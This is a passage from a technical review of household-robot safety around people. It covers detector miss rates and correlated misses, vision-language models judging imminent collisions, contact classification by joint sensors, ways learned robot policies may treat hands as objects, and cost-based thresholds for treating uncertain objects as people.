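With a threshold of half a metre, this formula predicted that 7.5%, 21.4% and 20.9% of stops would be justified in the three scenes. The measured shares were 7.5%, 20.0% and 18.8%. For a room four metres deep, the formula gives about 31%, so more than two-thirds of stops would be unnecessary even with perfect sensing.

The result also explains why a camera system using the lateral rule in Taiwo and Ekechi's earlier laboratory test missed no dangers but stopped needlessly in 65% of frames. A rule that stops for almost everyone will miss no dangers as long as the sideways estimates are accurate, so the perfect record doesn't necessarily show excellent perception.

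Both rules missed many dangers when they used real detections instead of true positions. The detector's recall was 0.43 in the Zara01 scene and 0.26 in the Hotel scene. The table shows the results for a robot that stops for anyone who triggers its rule, using a half-metre threshold. The last row adds a safety margin of twice the estimated uncertainty in the person's position.

| Stopping rule | Danger missed, Zara01 | Time stopped needlessly, Zara01 | Danger missed, Hotel | Time stopped needlessly, Hotel |
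|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lateral | 13.0% | 20.6% | 51.2% | 14.6% |
| Planar | 40.6% | 1.1% | 71.4% | 1.1% |
| Planar with margin | 15.1% | 11.7% | 46.7% | 14.0% |

With a more cautious stopping rule, a robot misses fewer dangers but spends more time standing still. In Hotel, though, even the most cautious rule missed nearly half of the danger, because no stopping rule can respond to a person the detector never reports.

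Taiwo and Ekechi also split the errors by cause, this time counting each pedestrian and robot as a separate pair. In Zara01, the planar rule missed 56.7% of dangerous moments. Of these, 33.0 percentage points were cases where the system had no position for the person, and 23.7 were cases where the position was wrong. In Hotel, the rule missed 77.5%, including 64.2 points from missing positions.

They then used Shapley attribution, a method from game theory, to divide the lateral rule's errors between the rule and the perception system. The method measures the effect of changing one factor, first with the other factor ideal and then with it as deployed, and averages the two results. In Zara01, neither the planar nor the lateral rule missed any dangers when positions were exact. With camera positions, switching from the planar to the lateral rule cut the miss rate from 56.7% to 38.8%. The rule's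 share is therefore half of that drop, or about −9 points. Perception's share is the average of 56.7 and 38.8, or about +48 points. For unnecessary stops, the rule added 6.9 points and poor perception removed 1.1, because a person the detector misses can't trigger a stop.

People are harder to detect in these views than in a typical robot's, because the cameras look down from a height on outdoor scenes full of small figures. Taiwo and Ekechi also used a detector trained on ordinary photographs without adapting it. Its recall was 0.09 over a six-frame trial in an even steeper view. *ROD-Dataset* (2026) reports recall between 0.76 and 0.86 for people in city streets when the camera is at a pedestrian's height.

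*Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) reports very low recall for off-the-shelf laser-scanner detectors looking down from a crane, and much better results after training on overhead data. The figures of 0.43 and 0.26 therefore illustrate the risk of mounting an unadapted detector high on a wall, but they are a poor estimate of how well a household robot's own cameras would perform. The robots in the study were also simulated and never moved, so it measured their decisions, not collisions.

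### Why ten frames are not ten separate chances

A robot's camera takes many images of an approaching person, so a miss in one frame may not matter if the detector succeeds in the next. How much this helps depends on whether the misses are related. Suppose a detector misses a person in 10% of frames, close to the smart cane's 9%, and has ten frames in which to notice someone approaching. If each miss is independent of the others, the chance of missing the person in all ten frames is

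$$0.1^{10}=10^{-10}$$

or one in ten billion. If the misses are fully correlated, so that the detector either finds a given person every time or never does, the chance is one in ten. The same miss rate per frame is compatible with both answers, which differ by a factor of a billion.

Real systems lie somewhere in between, but a small amount of correlation is enough to ruin the optimistic answer. Suppose that in a fraction $f$ of approaches the person is invisible to the detector throughout, perhaps because they are crawling or standing behind a counter, and that in the rest it misses each frame independently with probability $q$. The chance of missing the whole approach is

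$$P=f+(1-f)\,q^{10}$$

If $f$ is 1%, $q$ has to be about 9.1% to keep the overall miss rate at 10%. The second term is then negligible and $P$ is almost exactly one in a hundred, a hundred million times higher than if the misses were independent. Nearly all the danger comes from the few people whom the detector can't recognise at all, and taking more pictures of them from the same angle won't help.

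Such correlation is likely because ten frames at 25 frames a second last only 0.4 seconds, during which a person's clothing, posture and surroundings hardly change. In *Face versus Body Tracking for Human–Robot Interaction*, Wenninger and Skantze (2026) recorded people at close range through a social robot's camera. Other people or objects frequently hid them for more than 30 frames at about that rate, so a person could be hidden for the whole ten-frame approach.

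The pedestrian videos allow a rough check of whether misses are independent. In Zara01, a dangerous encounter lasted 2.8 samples on average, taken 0.4 seconds apart, and the planar rule missed 56.7% of dangerous samples. If the misses were independent and every encounter had the average length, the rule would have missed about 20% of encounters entirely. It actually missed 806 of 1,778, or 45%. In Hotel, the same calculation predicts 53%, but the rule missed 1,764 of 2,470, or 71%. Encounters vary in length, which would raise the predictions somewhat, but probably not by enough to close the gap. Taiwo and Ekechi also treat neighbouring frames as strongly correlated when they calculate their margins of error.

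Brandão points out that a moving vehicle takes successive images as it approaches a pedestrian, which may raise the chance of detection. A household robot could likewise move its head or compare images from several cameras. These measures help to the extent that they change the view, so a second camera beside the first adds little if the same blanket hides a person from both.

These probabilities can be compared with the targets that engineers set for safety equipment. A common target for a safety function, such as the circuit that stops a robot when someone opens a gate, is less than one dangerous failure per million hours of operation. This is the limit for Performance Level d in ISO 13849-1, an international standard for the safety-related parts of machine controls. If a person approaches the robot ten times an hour, the robot would miss one approach per billion hours if misses were independent,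 which is well within the target, but one every hour if they were fully correlated. If 1% of approaches are invisible, the robot would miss one every ten hours, a hundred thousand times the permitted rate.

However, the two numbers measure different things. The target covers equipment faults, such as a stuck relay, a broken cable or a frozen processor, but not the limits of recognition in a system that is working as designed. A camera and computer could run for a million hours without a fault and still miss every child under a blanket. A missed approach also isn't always dangerous, since the robot may be standing still or the person may step aside. If a robot's vision system is claimed to meet an industrial failure target, readers can therefore infer little about how often it misses people, and its makers would need to state that rate separately.

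### Judging whether contact is coming

A robot that has detected a person must still judge whether it is about to hit them, which depends on the shape of its body, its path and the distance between them. Some developers would like a VLM to make this judgement from camera images, and the self-driving laboratory described earlier already relies on one to decide whether a chemist is in the way.

*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests how well models detect and predict collisions, using a benchmark called TouchSafeBench. It contains 2,940 simulated indoor episodes in which a four-legged robot with an arm either follows a walking person or moves objects in a shared space. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on human judgment. The benchmark uses 450 short clips from these episodes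 for each of two tasks. In the first, a model looks at three moments and decides whether the robot is safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the second, it predicts whether either kind of collision is about to happen.

The answers were scored by Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the three types of answer. Each F1 score combines the share of the model's answers of that type that were right with the share of the true cases that it found. Guessing at random would score about 33%. The table gives the results for the models and a human expert using ordinary colour images from all four cameras.

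| | Current state | Early warning | Alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56.2% | 47.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.2% | 48.9% | 70.0% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46.3% | 40.8% | 34.0% |
| Human expert | 74.1% | 75.3% | 22.2% |

The 56.2% was the best score by any model on either task. The best early-warning score was 51.2%, which Gemini 3.1 Pro reached using coloured depth images from the cameras on the robot's arm and the person's head. With those two views, even the expert scored only 58.3% on the current state, compared with 50.9% for GPT-5.5, so part of the difficulty lies in what the cameras can show. The human reference is a single person who labelled each clip once and saw the two-camera and four-camera clips in a fixed order, so practice may have contributed to the improvement. The models date from the first half of 2026, and newer ones may do better.

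The last column of the table, which covers clips of near misses, matters most for everyday use. In a near miss, the person comes within 1.5 metres of the robot without colliding with it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro raised an alarm on most of these clips, so a robot that stopped at every alarm would stop almost every time someone walked past. Gemini Robotics-ER, which Google trained for robotics, raised far fewer false alarms but was no better at recognising real collisions.

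Replacing the camera images with an overhead map of the robot's and the person's paths cut the three models' false-alarm rates to 34%, 28% and 6%, in the order of the table, but made the models much worse at recognising contact that was already happening. Depth images on their own also lowered the scores for the current state, even though they contain the distances that a collision check needs. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't connect those distances to the size and position of the robot's body.

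The models did worst on collisions that didn't involve a person. Averaged over the tests, they recognised 39% of the clips in which the robot was touching the person and 21% of those in which it was touching furniture or a wall. When the robot was about to collide with its surroundings, about half of the models' errors came from identifying the person as the source of the risk. The models evidently focused on the person instead of where the robot was heading.

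Whether this mistake is dangerous depends on how the robot responds. If it stops at every alarm, it stops in time and the wrong explanation does no harm. But if it swerves away from the supposed danger to the person, it might steer into a bookcase, which could fall on someone. A robot that treats people as a protected category therefore also needs an accurate account of everything else it could hit.

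To check whether the failures came from the artificial images, Wang and colleagues also tested GPT-5.5 on 100 clips of a real wheeled robot moving among people, filmed by a camera on a participant's head. They asked whether the robot and the participant were within a metre of each other or about to be. The model got 52% right on the current distance, which is about chance, and 66% on the prediction. It applied the rule correctly to its own estimates of distance or movement in 98 of the clips, but its distance estimates on the first task correlated only weakly with the measured ones (0.24). The obvious remedy is to take distance from a sensor that measures it and calculate the gap from a model of the robot's body, leaving the VLM to interpret what the person is doing.

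### Recognising a person by touch

If the cameras miss a person and the robot makes contact, it has one more chance to recognise them by touch. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (Hehli, Heiniger and colleagues, 2025) does this with the sensors already in the joints of a commercial arm, so the robot needs no special skin. The sensors measure the twisting force at each joint and how far its position and speed depart from the commanded values. A soft forearm pushes back differently from a metal bar, and a neural network can learn the difference from 200 milliseconds of these readings.

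Earlier systems classified contacts as soft or hard and assumed that soft ones were with humans. This is risky because a hard contact can be an elbow or shin, and a soft one can be a rubber part. Hehli and colleagues instead trained their network on three classes: a dummy human arm, a plastic tube and an aluminium bar. It was right in 82 of 90 live tests (91.11%). It recognised all 30 contacts with the dummy arm, but mistook the tube for a person once and the bar once. Most of its other errors confused plastic with aluminium, which would matter little for safety.

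Even with a perfect score in 30 trials, the true miss rate could be almost 10%. The tests also used the same arm movements as the training, with objects fixed in place, and the "human" was always the dummy arm. A real person might flinch, wear a thick sleeve or get hit on the shoulder. All the errors on plastic came from two of the five movements, which suggests that the network had partly learned the movements themselves and might do worse on new ones.

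The method also adds an estimated delay of 127 to 232 milliseconds, because the system collects 8 to 15 predictions and takes the majority result to keep the classification stable. The version in the live tests used 15, and an arm moving at 25 centimetres a second would travel almost six centimetres during that delay, far enough to trap a hand against a worktop. A robot should therefore stop or yield at any unexpected contact, before it has classified what it touched. The classification can then inform the next step, such as opening the gripper and backing away from a person, or carrying on after a bump against a chair.

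## How learned affordances come to be applied to people

A robot can detect a person correctly and still treat part of them as an object. Detection only adds information about the person to the system. Affordance misattribution happens afterwards, when the policy picks an action suited to a bottle or handle and directs it at a person's forearm or fingers.

The distinction matters because a better detector may not prevent misattribution. Let $m$ be the miss rate, $h_m$ the chance that the robot acts on a person as an object after missing them, and $h_s$ the chance that it does so after detecting them. The overall chance is

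$$P=m\,h_m+(1-m)\,h_s$$

With perfect detection, $m$ is zero and $P$ still equals $h_s$. If the policy does not use the detection, $h_m$ and $h_s$ are equal, so a better detector does not change $P$.

A VLA model has no separate detector, so the nearest equivalent to a detection is information about the person in the network's internal activations. That information does not necessarily affect the robot's movement. *Sight* (2026), which deals with two-armed robots choosing among several objects, cites recent findings that a policy can encode which object is the target without using that information to choose which one it picks up. *Bridging Embodiment Gaps* (2025) reports that people moving around in view had "zero influence" on a VLA model's performance, provided they didn't cover or interrupt the workspace. It counts this as robustness, which is reasonable for people standing well back from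 the table, but the result excludes people who reach into or block the workspace, and those cases matter most for safety.

Misattribution could arise in at least five ways, some better supported by evidence than others. Robots have struggled with objects in a person's hand in tests with both simulated and real people. For replayed movements, badly chosen parts and grasps that never happened, almost all the evidence comes from objects, so the danger to people is an inference. The idea that training on human video adds to the problem is only a hypothesis.

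### Replayed movements

Many VLA models score above 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tasks. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025; a different group from the one behind HARP-Bench) argue that these scores largely reflect memorisation, because the test scenes are almost identical to the training scenes. In one task, the robot had to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When they replaced the dressing with alphabet soup, the robot grasped the soup. When they removed the dressing without replacing it, the arm reached for the usual spot and grasped at the air. Replacing the instruction with random letters barely changed the movement.

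A hand resting in that spot would be in the way of the grasp. The policy could reach for that spot without misclassifying the hand as a bottle, because its movement seems to depend very little on what is there. But these examples are single demonstrations, not measured rates, and none involved a person. A hand also changes the image more than a missing bottle does, and nobody knows whether that would interrupt the movement.

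The group also tested the models with the object moved from its usual position in the simulator. The success rates of π0 and OpenVLA, an open-source VLA model, fell to zero once the object was more than 0.2 units away. π0.5 still succeeded sometimes at distances up to about 0.4 units.

More varied training seems to reduce replay. LIBERO-Safety (Cui et al.) trained π0.5 on a wide range of layouts, with demonstrations that curved around obstacles, and then removed the obstacles. The arm went straight to its target instead of repeating the detours. This makes replay look more like a result of narrow training than a fixed property of VLA models. Replay could return if a developer fine-tuned a broadly trained model on a few recordings from one kitchen.

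A related problem occurs on real robots. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) put a single object (ketchup, mustard, coffee or olive oil) on a table and asked the robot for either that object or a different one, running each combination 20 times. A robot asked for mustard when there is only ketchup should leave the ketchup alone. But π0, π0.5 and a variant called π0-FAST picked up the wrong object at high rates in almost every mismatched combination, often more than 75% of the time.

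Vo and colleagues attribute this partly to fine-tuning data in which the requested object is always present, so the policy learns to grasp whenever something graspable is in view. Demonstrations in which the right response is to hold back could correct this, such as Song and colleagues' recordings of operators pulling the robot arms away from people. Vo and colleagues didn't test whether a bare hand looks enough like a grocery item to trigger a grasp.

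### Choosing the wrong part

A robot can also choose the right object but act on the wrong part of it. Sattigeri (2026), in *Part Grounding, Not Action Knowledge*, showed eight VLMs pictures of 19 objects with moving parts, such as cameras, fridges and drawers, and asked what motion a robot should apply. When the models could choose which part to discuss, they were right for 16% to 47% of the objects. Answering "pull" every time would have been right for 53%. For the eight objects with a button or key to press, the models correctly answered "push" once in 64 attempts.

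The models had learned what buttons do, but when asked about a camera, they described how to pick it up. Once Sattigeri named the part, their accuracy rose to between 68% and 95%, and each model identified at least seven of the eight pushes.

Some of that gap comes from the question, as Sattigeri acknowledges, because a robot could reasonably pick up a camera. A second test gives clearer evidence of a weakness. The models had to mark where a robot should grasp each object, and on the same 19 pictures none of them did better than always guessing the centre of the image, though three of the eight clearly did on photographs of tools.

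These were VLMs, not robot policies, and the pictures showed only objects. Still, small errors of this kind would matter much more around people. When someone hands over a mug, the safe place to hold it may be only a few centimetres from their fingers. A request to take someone's coat is even harder to carry out safely if they are wearing it.

Handovers to people provide some evidence. *LLM-Handover* (2025) reports 60 handovers by a robot, using 12 kinds of object, and about 4% failed because the robot misidentified a part of the object. Although this mistake was not about the person's body, it can still endanger them. If a robot holds a knife by the handle, the person has to take it by the blade.

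### Carrying on after a failed grasp

Policies sometimes continue a task as if a failed step had worked. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) calls this state hallucination and distinguishes three forms. In a grasp hallucination, the gripper closes in empty space. In a transport hallucination, the closed gripper travels to the destination without the object. In a place hallucination, the gripper opens at the destination with nothing to release. The table shows how often each form occurred in simulated pick-and-place tasks, before and after a correction to the models.

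| Share of runs | OpenVLA, before | OpenVLA, after | π0.5, before | π0.5, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any hallucination | 70.0% | 44.0% | 40.0% | 22.9% |
| Grasp | 70.0% | 44.0% | 39.0% | 22.9% |
| Transport | 38.0% | 20.0% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Place | 16.0% | 6.0% | 1.9% | 0.0% |
| Task completed | 26.0% | 58.0% | 41.9% | 54.3% |

The two models ran on different benchmarks, so the table doesn't show which is more prone to the problem. Success rates can also hide the problem. Before the correction, OpenVLA hallucinated but still finished the task in one run out of ten.

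To find the correction, Lee and colleagues looked inside the networks. In runs with hallucinations, the models paid less attention to the gripper and the target, and more to the background. The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations down into features, only a few of which are active at once. For each feature $j$ and image region $r$, such as the gripper, they calculated

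$$s_{r,j}=\bar m_{\text{HF},r,j}-\tfrac12\left(\bar m_{\text{CS},r,j}+\bar m_{\text{NF},r,j}\right)$$

Here $\bar m$ is the feature's average peak activation in each group of runs: failed with a hallucination (HF), successful without one (CS) and failed without one (NF). A high score links the feature to hallucination in particular, not to failure in general. Using this and related scores, the researchers selected five combinations of feature and region to suppress and five to strengthen, and trained the models further. Hallucinations became less common, which suggests that the features help cause them.

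All these tests involved objects, but the same errors could hurt people. A gripper that closes too early closes on whatever is there, including fingers. A policy that doesn't detect that it has missed the mug may also fail to detect that it has caught a sleeve, and could drag the person's arm towards the sink. In a handover, the equivalent error would be releasing a knife before the other person has hold of it. The closest result with a simulated person present comes from HRIBench, where policies often continued a plan after someone had made it out of date, though this was a failure to update the plan rather than to detect an empty gripper.

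### Objects in a person's hand

Held objects are difficult because the target is touching a person. People design handles for hands, so the best place to grasp a held mug or pan is often where someone's fingers already are. A model that learned where to grasp by watching people handle things would tend to aim for the same place.

HARP-Bench has two tasks in which the robot takes an object from the simulated person, a knife in one and a small object in the other. The learned policies never succeeded with the knife, and Zhou and colleagues report four successes in 400 attempts with the small object. The scripted expert succeeded in 99% of small-object episodes and 100% of knife episodes when it had information about the person, but in only 32% and 0% without it. These scores don't show how often a gripper closed on a hand, because the benchmark's failure categories don't separate pinches from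 bumps.

*Modeling Dynamic Hand-Object Interactions with Applications to Human-Robot Handovers* (2025) describes a pilot study in which people offered a robot ten objects, each in three poses with either hand. In one pose, the person held the object from above, so it hid much of the hand. A handover counted as a failure if the robot pinched the person's hand or was about to. GA-DDPG, an earlier learned grasping method, tended to fail more often through unstable grasps and collisions with the hand. GA-DDPG isn't a VLA model, but this is the most direct evidence that a grasping policy can reach for an object and hit the hand holding it.

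Learned policies can take objects from people. A humanoid in *VioLA* (2026), controlled by a policy learned from human data, took a toy dumpling from someone's hand, carried it across a desk and let go, without training on that task. But a completed handover doesn't prove that the robot avoided the person's fingers.

The angle of the object may add to the difficulty. Cui and colleagues tested whether policies could grasp objects by a suitable part, with no person involved. π0.5 succeeded in 78.7% of episodes when the objects were in standard poses, but only 35.3% when they were at unfamiliar angles. For OpenVLA-OFT, the figures were 50.0% and 1.3%. People hold things at many angles, so a policy may have trouble with a mug in someone's hand even without the added difficulty of the fingers around it.

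Making affordances explicit doesn't necessarily solve the problem. The model that Yu, You and colleagues (2026), in *AffordanceVLA*, describe predicts which object to use, where to touch it and how its shape is arranged in space. For the "where" part, it learns a map of contact points, with this penalty for each point $i$:

$$-\big[M_i\log p_i+(1-M_i)\log(1-p_i)\big]$$

$M_i$ is the correct value, close to 1 where the robot should touch and 0 elsewhere, and $p_i$ is the model's prediction. Wherever $M_i$ is zero, the penalty is $-\log(1-p_i)$. The model can therefore learn that a knuckle is the wrong place to grasp a mug, but the penalty is the same for a knuckle as for the table. π0.5's training objective also lacks this distinction. A protected category would have to make touching a person count as worse than touching an object.

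Methods that help a policy concentrate on its target could even remove the person from its input. To stop wrong-object grasps, Vo and colleagues use a VLM to find the parts of the image that matter for the instruction, and mask out the rest before the image reaches the policy. This greatly reduces distraction from clutter. But unless the VLM classifies a hand around a mug as relevant, the mask could hide the hand and leave the mug. A safety filter that needs the target's identity to permit contact with it has a related problem, because the hand is so close to the target.

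Some systems designed for handovers represent the hand separately. *Learning human-to-robot handovers through 3D scene reconstruction* (2025) uses a detector to outline the hand and the object, and sets a safety threshold of 10 centimetres between the grasp and the person. It also reports a "safety rate", the share of successful grasps that don't harm the hand. This excludes failed grasps, so a robot could pinch someone and drop the object without lowering its safety rate.

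Song and colleagues instead count any contact with an object in a person's hand as a safety failure, and had operators pull back from such objects as they would from the person. The rule makes sense when two people are working side by side, but a robot that followed it everywhere could never accept a mug someone held out. The camera image may look much the same whether or not the person is offering the mug, so a robot needs to recognise the offer as well as the hand.

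### Training on human video

Developers would like to train robots on videos of people, which are far easier to collect than robot demonstrations. Kareer, Pertsch and colleagues (2025) tried this with π0.5 in *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They recorded about 14 hours of people doing household tasks with cameras on their heads and wrists. Software tracked each hand and used the palm and two fingers to define a position and orientation like those of a gripper. The model then learned to predict the hand's movements with the same training objective it used for robots. The tests used homes, objects or rules that had appeared only in the human recordings.

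| Task | Robot data only | With human video |
|---|---|---|
| Tidying a spice rack in a new home | 32% | 71% |
| Tidying a dresser in a new home | 25% | 50% |
| Clearing a table with new objects | 53% | 63% |
| Sorting eggs by colour | 57% | 78% |

The benefit of human video depended on how varied the model's earlier robot training had been. With no such training, or only a quarter of the available variety, human video didn't help. It helped substantially at three-quarters or more, and most when the earlier training also included other types of robot. Kareer and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations of human and robot recordings. Without earlier robot training, the two formed separate groups, but they increasingly overlapped as training became more varied.

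Other projects merge hands and grippers by design. The annotation rules in *PerturBot* (2026) forbid the word "gripper", so "the left gripper closes" becomes "the left hand closes". *Wh0* (2026) converts robot movements into movements of a model human hand. Both are practical ways to combine data, but they remove some of the distinctions between a robot's gripper and a person's hand.

This could make a policy less likely to treat hands as something to avoid. Two-armed robots can pass objects from one gripper to the other, and contact between two grippers is seldom a serious problem. If a policy represents a person's hand as another gripper, it might take a mug from the person with the same movement and force it would use with a gripper. Kareer and colleagues did not test this, and their robots' tasks did not measure how the policy behaves around a bystander's hand.

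There are good reasons to doubt the hypothesis. The overlap appeared in a two-dimensional plot of averages over whole scenes, which can't show whether the model confuses individual hands. A network can represent how a hand moves separately from whose hand it is. The wearer's hands enter the picture from below, while a bystander's usually come from the side or from across the table. Kareer and colleagues also couldn't reliably estimate how open a person's hand was, so the model learned to open and close the gripper from robot data alone. Videos of several people working together might even help, because people usually avoid grabbing each other's hands.

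### A test with hands, dolls and people

Nobody appears to have published a test that compares how the same policy treats a hand, a doll, a mannequin and a living person. LIBERO-Safety comes closest with its simulated hands, but it has no lookalikes for comparison. An experiment on human video could fill both gaps.

Researchers could start with one pretrained model and fine-tune two versions, one with human video and the other with extra robot demonstrations of the same tasks. Both versions should succeed equally often with nobody present, so that a difference in skill doesn't distort the comparison. Both should also train on the same demonstrations of a robot pulling back from people. Without these demonstrations, the two versions might not give hands any extra room, and researchers couldn't test whether human video weakens that behavior.

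During ordinary tasks, the researchers would then put different things in the arm's way: a lifelike artificial hand, a doll, a mannequin's hand, another robot's gripper and a plain block of the same size as the hand. Each hand should appear both empty and holding the target, and should enter from the robot's side as well as from across the table. Trials with real people could follow on an arm with strict force limits. If $d$ is the average closest distance between the robot and the item, the effect of human video is

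$$\Delta=(d_{\text{hand}}-d_{\text{block}})_{\text{video}}-(d_{\text{hand}}-d_{\text{block}})_{\text{no video}}$$

A negative $\Delta$ would mean that human video had reduced the extra room the robot gives a hand. Under the hypothesis, the reduction should also be larger when the earlier robot training was more varied, because that variety brought the human and robot representations together. Stronger evidence that the robot represents the hand as another manipulator would be if it treats the hand like the gripper but stays further from the block.

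Measuring distance alone would miss the worst outcome, a gripper closing on a hand. *Robust Skills, Brittle Grounding* (2026) counts grasps of any object separately from grasps of the requested one, and the same method could count grasps of hands. Telling a 10% rate from a 20% rate would take about 200 trials of each version, using the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lee and colleagues' region-by-region analysis could then show whether the same internal features respond to the robot's own gripper and to a bystander's hand.

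## Who counts as a person, what priority they get, and when contact is allowed

A robot will often be unsure whether something is a person, so it needs a rule for those cases. A lump under a blanket is usually a pillow, but it could be a child. If the robot treated the lump as a child only when that was more likely than not, it would sometimes press down on a child. The threshold for treating something as a person therefore has to be well below 50%, and how far below depends on how bad it is to mistake a person for an object compared with the reverse.

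### How much doubt is enough

Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, gives the standard way to work this out. Let $p$ be the probability that the thing is a person, $C_{\text{miss}}$ the cost of treating a person as an object, and $C_{\text{false}}$ the cost of treating an object as a person. Treating the thing as an object has an expected cost of $p\,C_{\text{miss}}$, and treating it as a person has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}$. The robot should treat it as a person when that is the cheaper choice:

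$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{false}}<p\,C_{\text{miss}}\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad p>\frac{C_{\text{false}}}{C_{\text{miss}}+C_{\text{false}}}$$

If failing to detect a person is 10,000 times as bad as stopping when nobody is there, the robot should stop whenever the probability that a person is present exceeds 1/10,001, or about 0.0001. It may smooth a blanket, for example, only if it is about 99.99% sure that nobody is under it.

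Even a ratio of 10,000 may be too low. Suppose a household would pay five cents to avoid one pointless stop. At that ratio, a miss counts as a $500 loss. If one miss in a hundred leads to an injury, each injury counts as a $50,000 loss, which many parents would think far too little for a child's crushed hand. The right ratio also depends on what the robot is doing. It should be higher when the gripper holds a knife, and it can be lower for a slow, padded arm carrying a towel.

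Elkan also warns against inconsistent accounting. A stop delays the robot by the same few seconds whether or not someone is there, so it is a mistake to count the delay only when the stop was needless. Here the correction only moves the threshold from 1 in 10,001 to 1 in 10,000, but it matters much more when the stop itself can hurt someone.

### Why the probabilities have to be right

The formula is only as reliable as $p$. A detector is calibrated when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the detections it scores at 0.8 are correct. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) notes that detectors often lose calibration in new settings, where their scores can be too high or too low.

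Scores that are slightly too high would be enough to immobilise a robot with such a low threshold. Suppose a detector learned from examples of which half were people, and now works in a home where only one candidate in a thousand is a person. If people and objects otherwise look the same in both places, the correct probability $p'$ follows from the detector's score $p$:

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}$$

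Here $b$ is the share of people in the training examples and $b'$ is the share in the home. A coat on a chair that scores 5% has about a 1 in 19,000 chance of being a person, which is below the 0.01% threshold. A robot that used the raw score would stop for the coat, because 5% is 500 times the threshold. It would also stop for every cushion and bin bag that scored more than 0.01%.

Scores that are too low cause the opposite problem. If a detector gives a child under a blanket a score of one in a million, the robot carries on even if its makers set a very high penalty for missing a person. The formula above can't correct this because it assumes that people in the home look like those in the training data.

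Besides being calibrated, the detector has to tell people and objects apart well enough to score most objects below the threshold of 0.0001. If 1% of the places a robot might reach contain a person, a detector that gives every place a score of exactly 1% is perfectly calibrated. But every score is a hundred times the threshold, so the robot never moves.

Showing that it does so takes a lot of data. If a tester examined 30,000 things a detector scored below the threshold and found no people, the true share of people could still be as high as 1 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). Ordinary calibration tests don't focus on this range. According to *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025), low-confidence detections cluster near zero, a known weakness of the most common calibration measure for detectors.

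The same review points out that missed objects have no score at all. This undermines the whole calculation, since a robot can't compare a missing number with a threshold. Riedlinger, Maag and Gottschalk (2025), in *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space*, try to fill the gap with a network that estimates a density $\lambda$ of objects at every point in the image, including points where it detects nothing. The probability that a region $A$ is occupied is then

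$$P(\text{occupied})=1-e^{-\Lambda(A)},\qquad \Lambda(A)=\int_A\lambda(\xi)\,d\xi$$

For small values this is almost equal to $\Lambda(A)$, the expected number of objects in the region. A robot could add up the expected number of people along its planned path and proceed only if the total was below 0.0001. Riedlinger and colleagues report good calibration on street scenes, indoor robot data and drone images. However, their regions are areas of a two-dimensional image, not the three-dimensional space a robot arm moves through.

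Developers can also set the cut-off directly from test recordings, so that the robot misses no more than a chosen share of people. *Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) studies this choice for fire alarms, and notes that better-calibrated scores don't by themselves guarantee any particular miss rate. But a cut-off tuned in one place isn't guaranteed to work in another. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) makes this point about detectors that move from clear weather into fog, and it would also apply to a robot tuned in a show home and then used in a cluttered flat.

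*Confidence Calibration in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) uses a VLA model's confidence score to estimate whether the robot will complete its task. That score is no substitute for checking whether a person is in the way, because a robot could be rightly confident of getting a plate into the sink while someone's hand was in its path.

### Slowing down to look again

So far the robot has had only two choices, to carry on or to stop. A cheaper one is to slow down and take another look. *Fragility-aware Classification for Risk Characterization and Robust Learning* (2025) works out the thresholds for a similar case in medicine, where a computer can refer a doubtful patient for manual review. Adapted to a robot, with $C_{\text{look}}$ as the cost of another look, the rule is to carry on below $\theta_{\text{go}}$, stop above $\theta_{\text{stop}}$ and look again in between:

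$$\theta_{\text{go}}=\min\left\{\frac{C_{\text{look}}}{C_{\text{miss}}},\,\tau\right\},\qquad \theta_{\text{stop}}=\max\left\{1-\frac{C_{\text{look}}}{C_{\text{false}}},\,\tau\right\}$$

Here $\tau$ is the original threshold of about 0.0001. If another look is a tenth as bad as a false stop, $\theta_{\text{go}}$ is 0.00001 and $\theta_{\text{stop}}$ is 0.9. The robot would look again at anything with more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of being a person, but would stop outright only when the chance exceeded 90%.

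That upper figure depends on the second look never failing. If the second look misses 5% of people and raises no false alarms, looking again has an expected loss of $0.1+0.05\times 10{,}000\,p$, in units of one false stop, while stopping has an expected loss of $1-p$. Looking again has the lower expected loss only while $p$ is below about 0.18%, so the upper threshold falls from 90% to that level. Repeated looks from the same angle tend to miss the same people, so the robot would do better to change its viewpoint or ask whoever is in the room.

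### A person unless shown otherwise

*Vision-Based Safe Human-Robot Collaboration with Uncertainty Guarantees* (Thumm, Frei and colleagues, 2026) explains that factory systems that stop for anything in a safety zone in effect treat every object there as human and assume it takes up as much room as a person with outstretched arms. A household robot could make the same assumption only about unidentified things that move or give off heat.

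The threshold makes such a default easy to justify. Suppose that one in five unidentified moving things in a home is a person, so the odds are 0.25. To get the odds below 0.0001, the robot needs evidence that cuts them by a factor of 2,500. If a detector misses 10% of people and rarely raises a false alarm, its failure to report a person cuts the odds only about tenfold, which leaves a 2.4% chance that the thing is a person. The robot also needs positive evidence that the thing is something else, such as a radio signal from the robot vacuum cleaner at the same spot.

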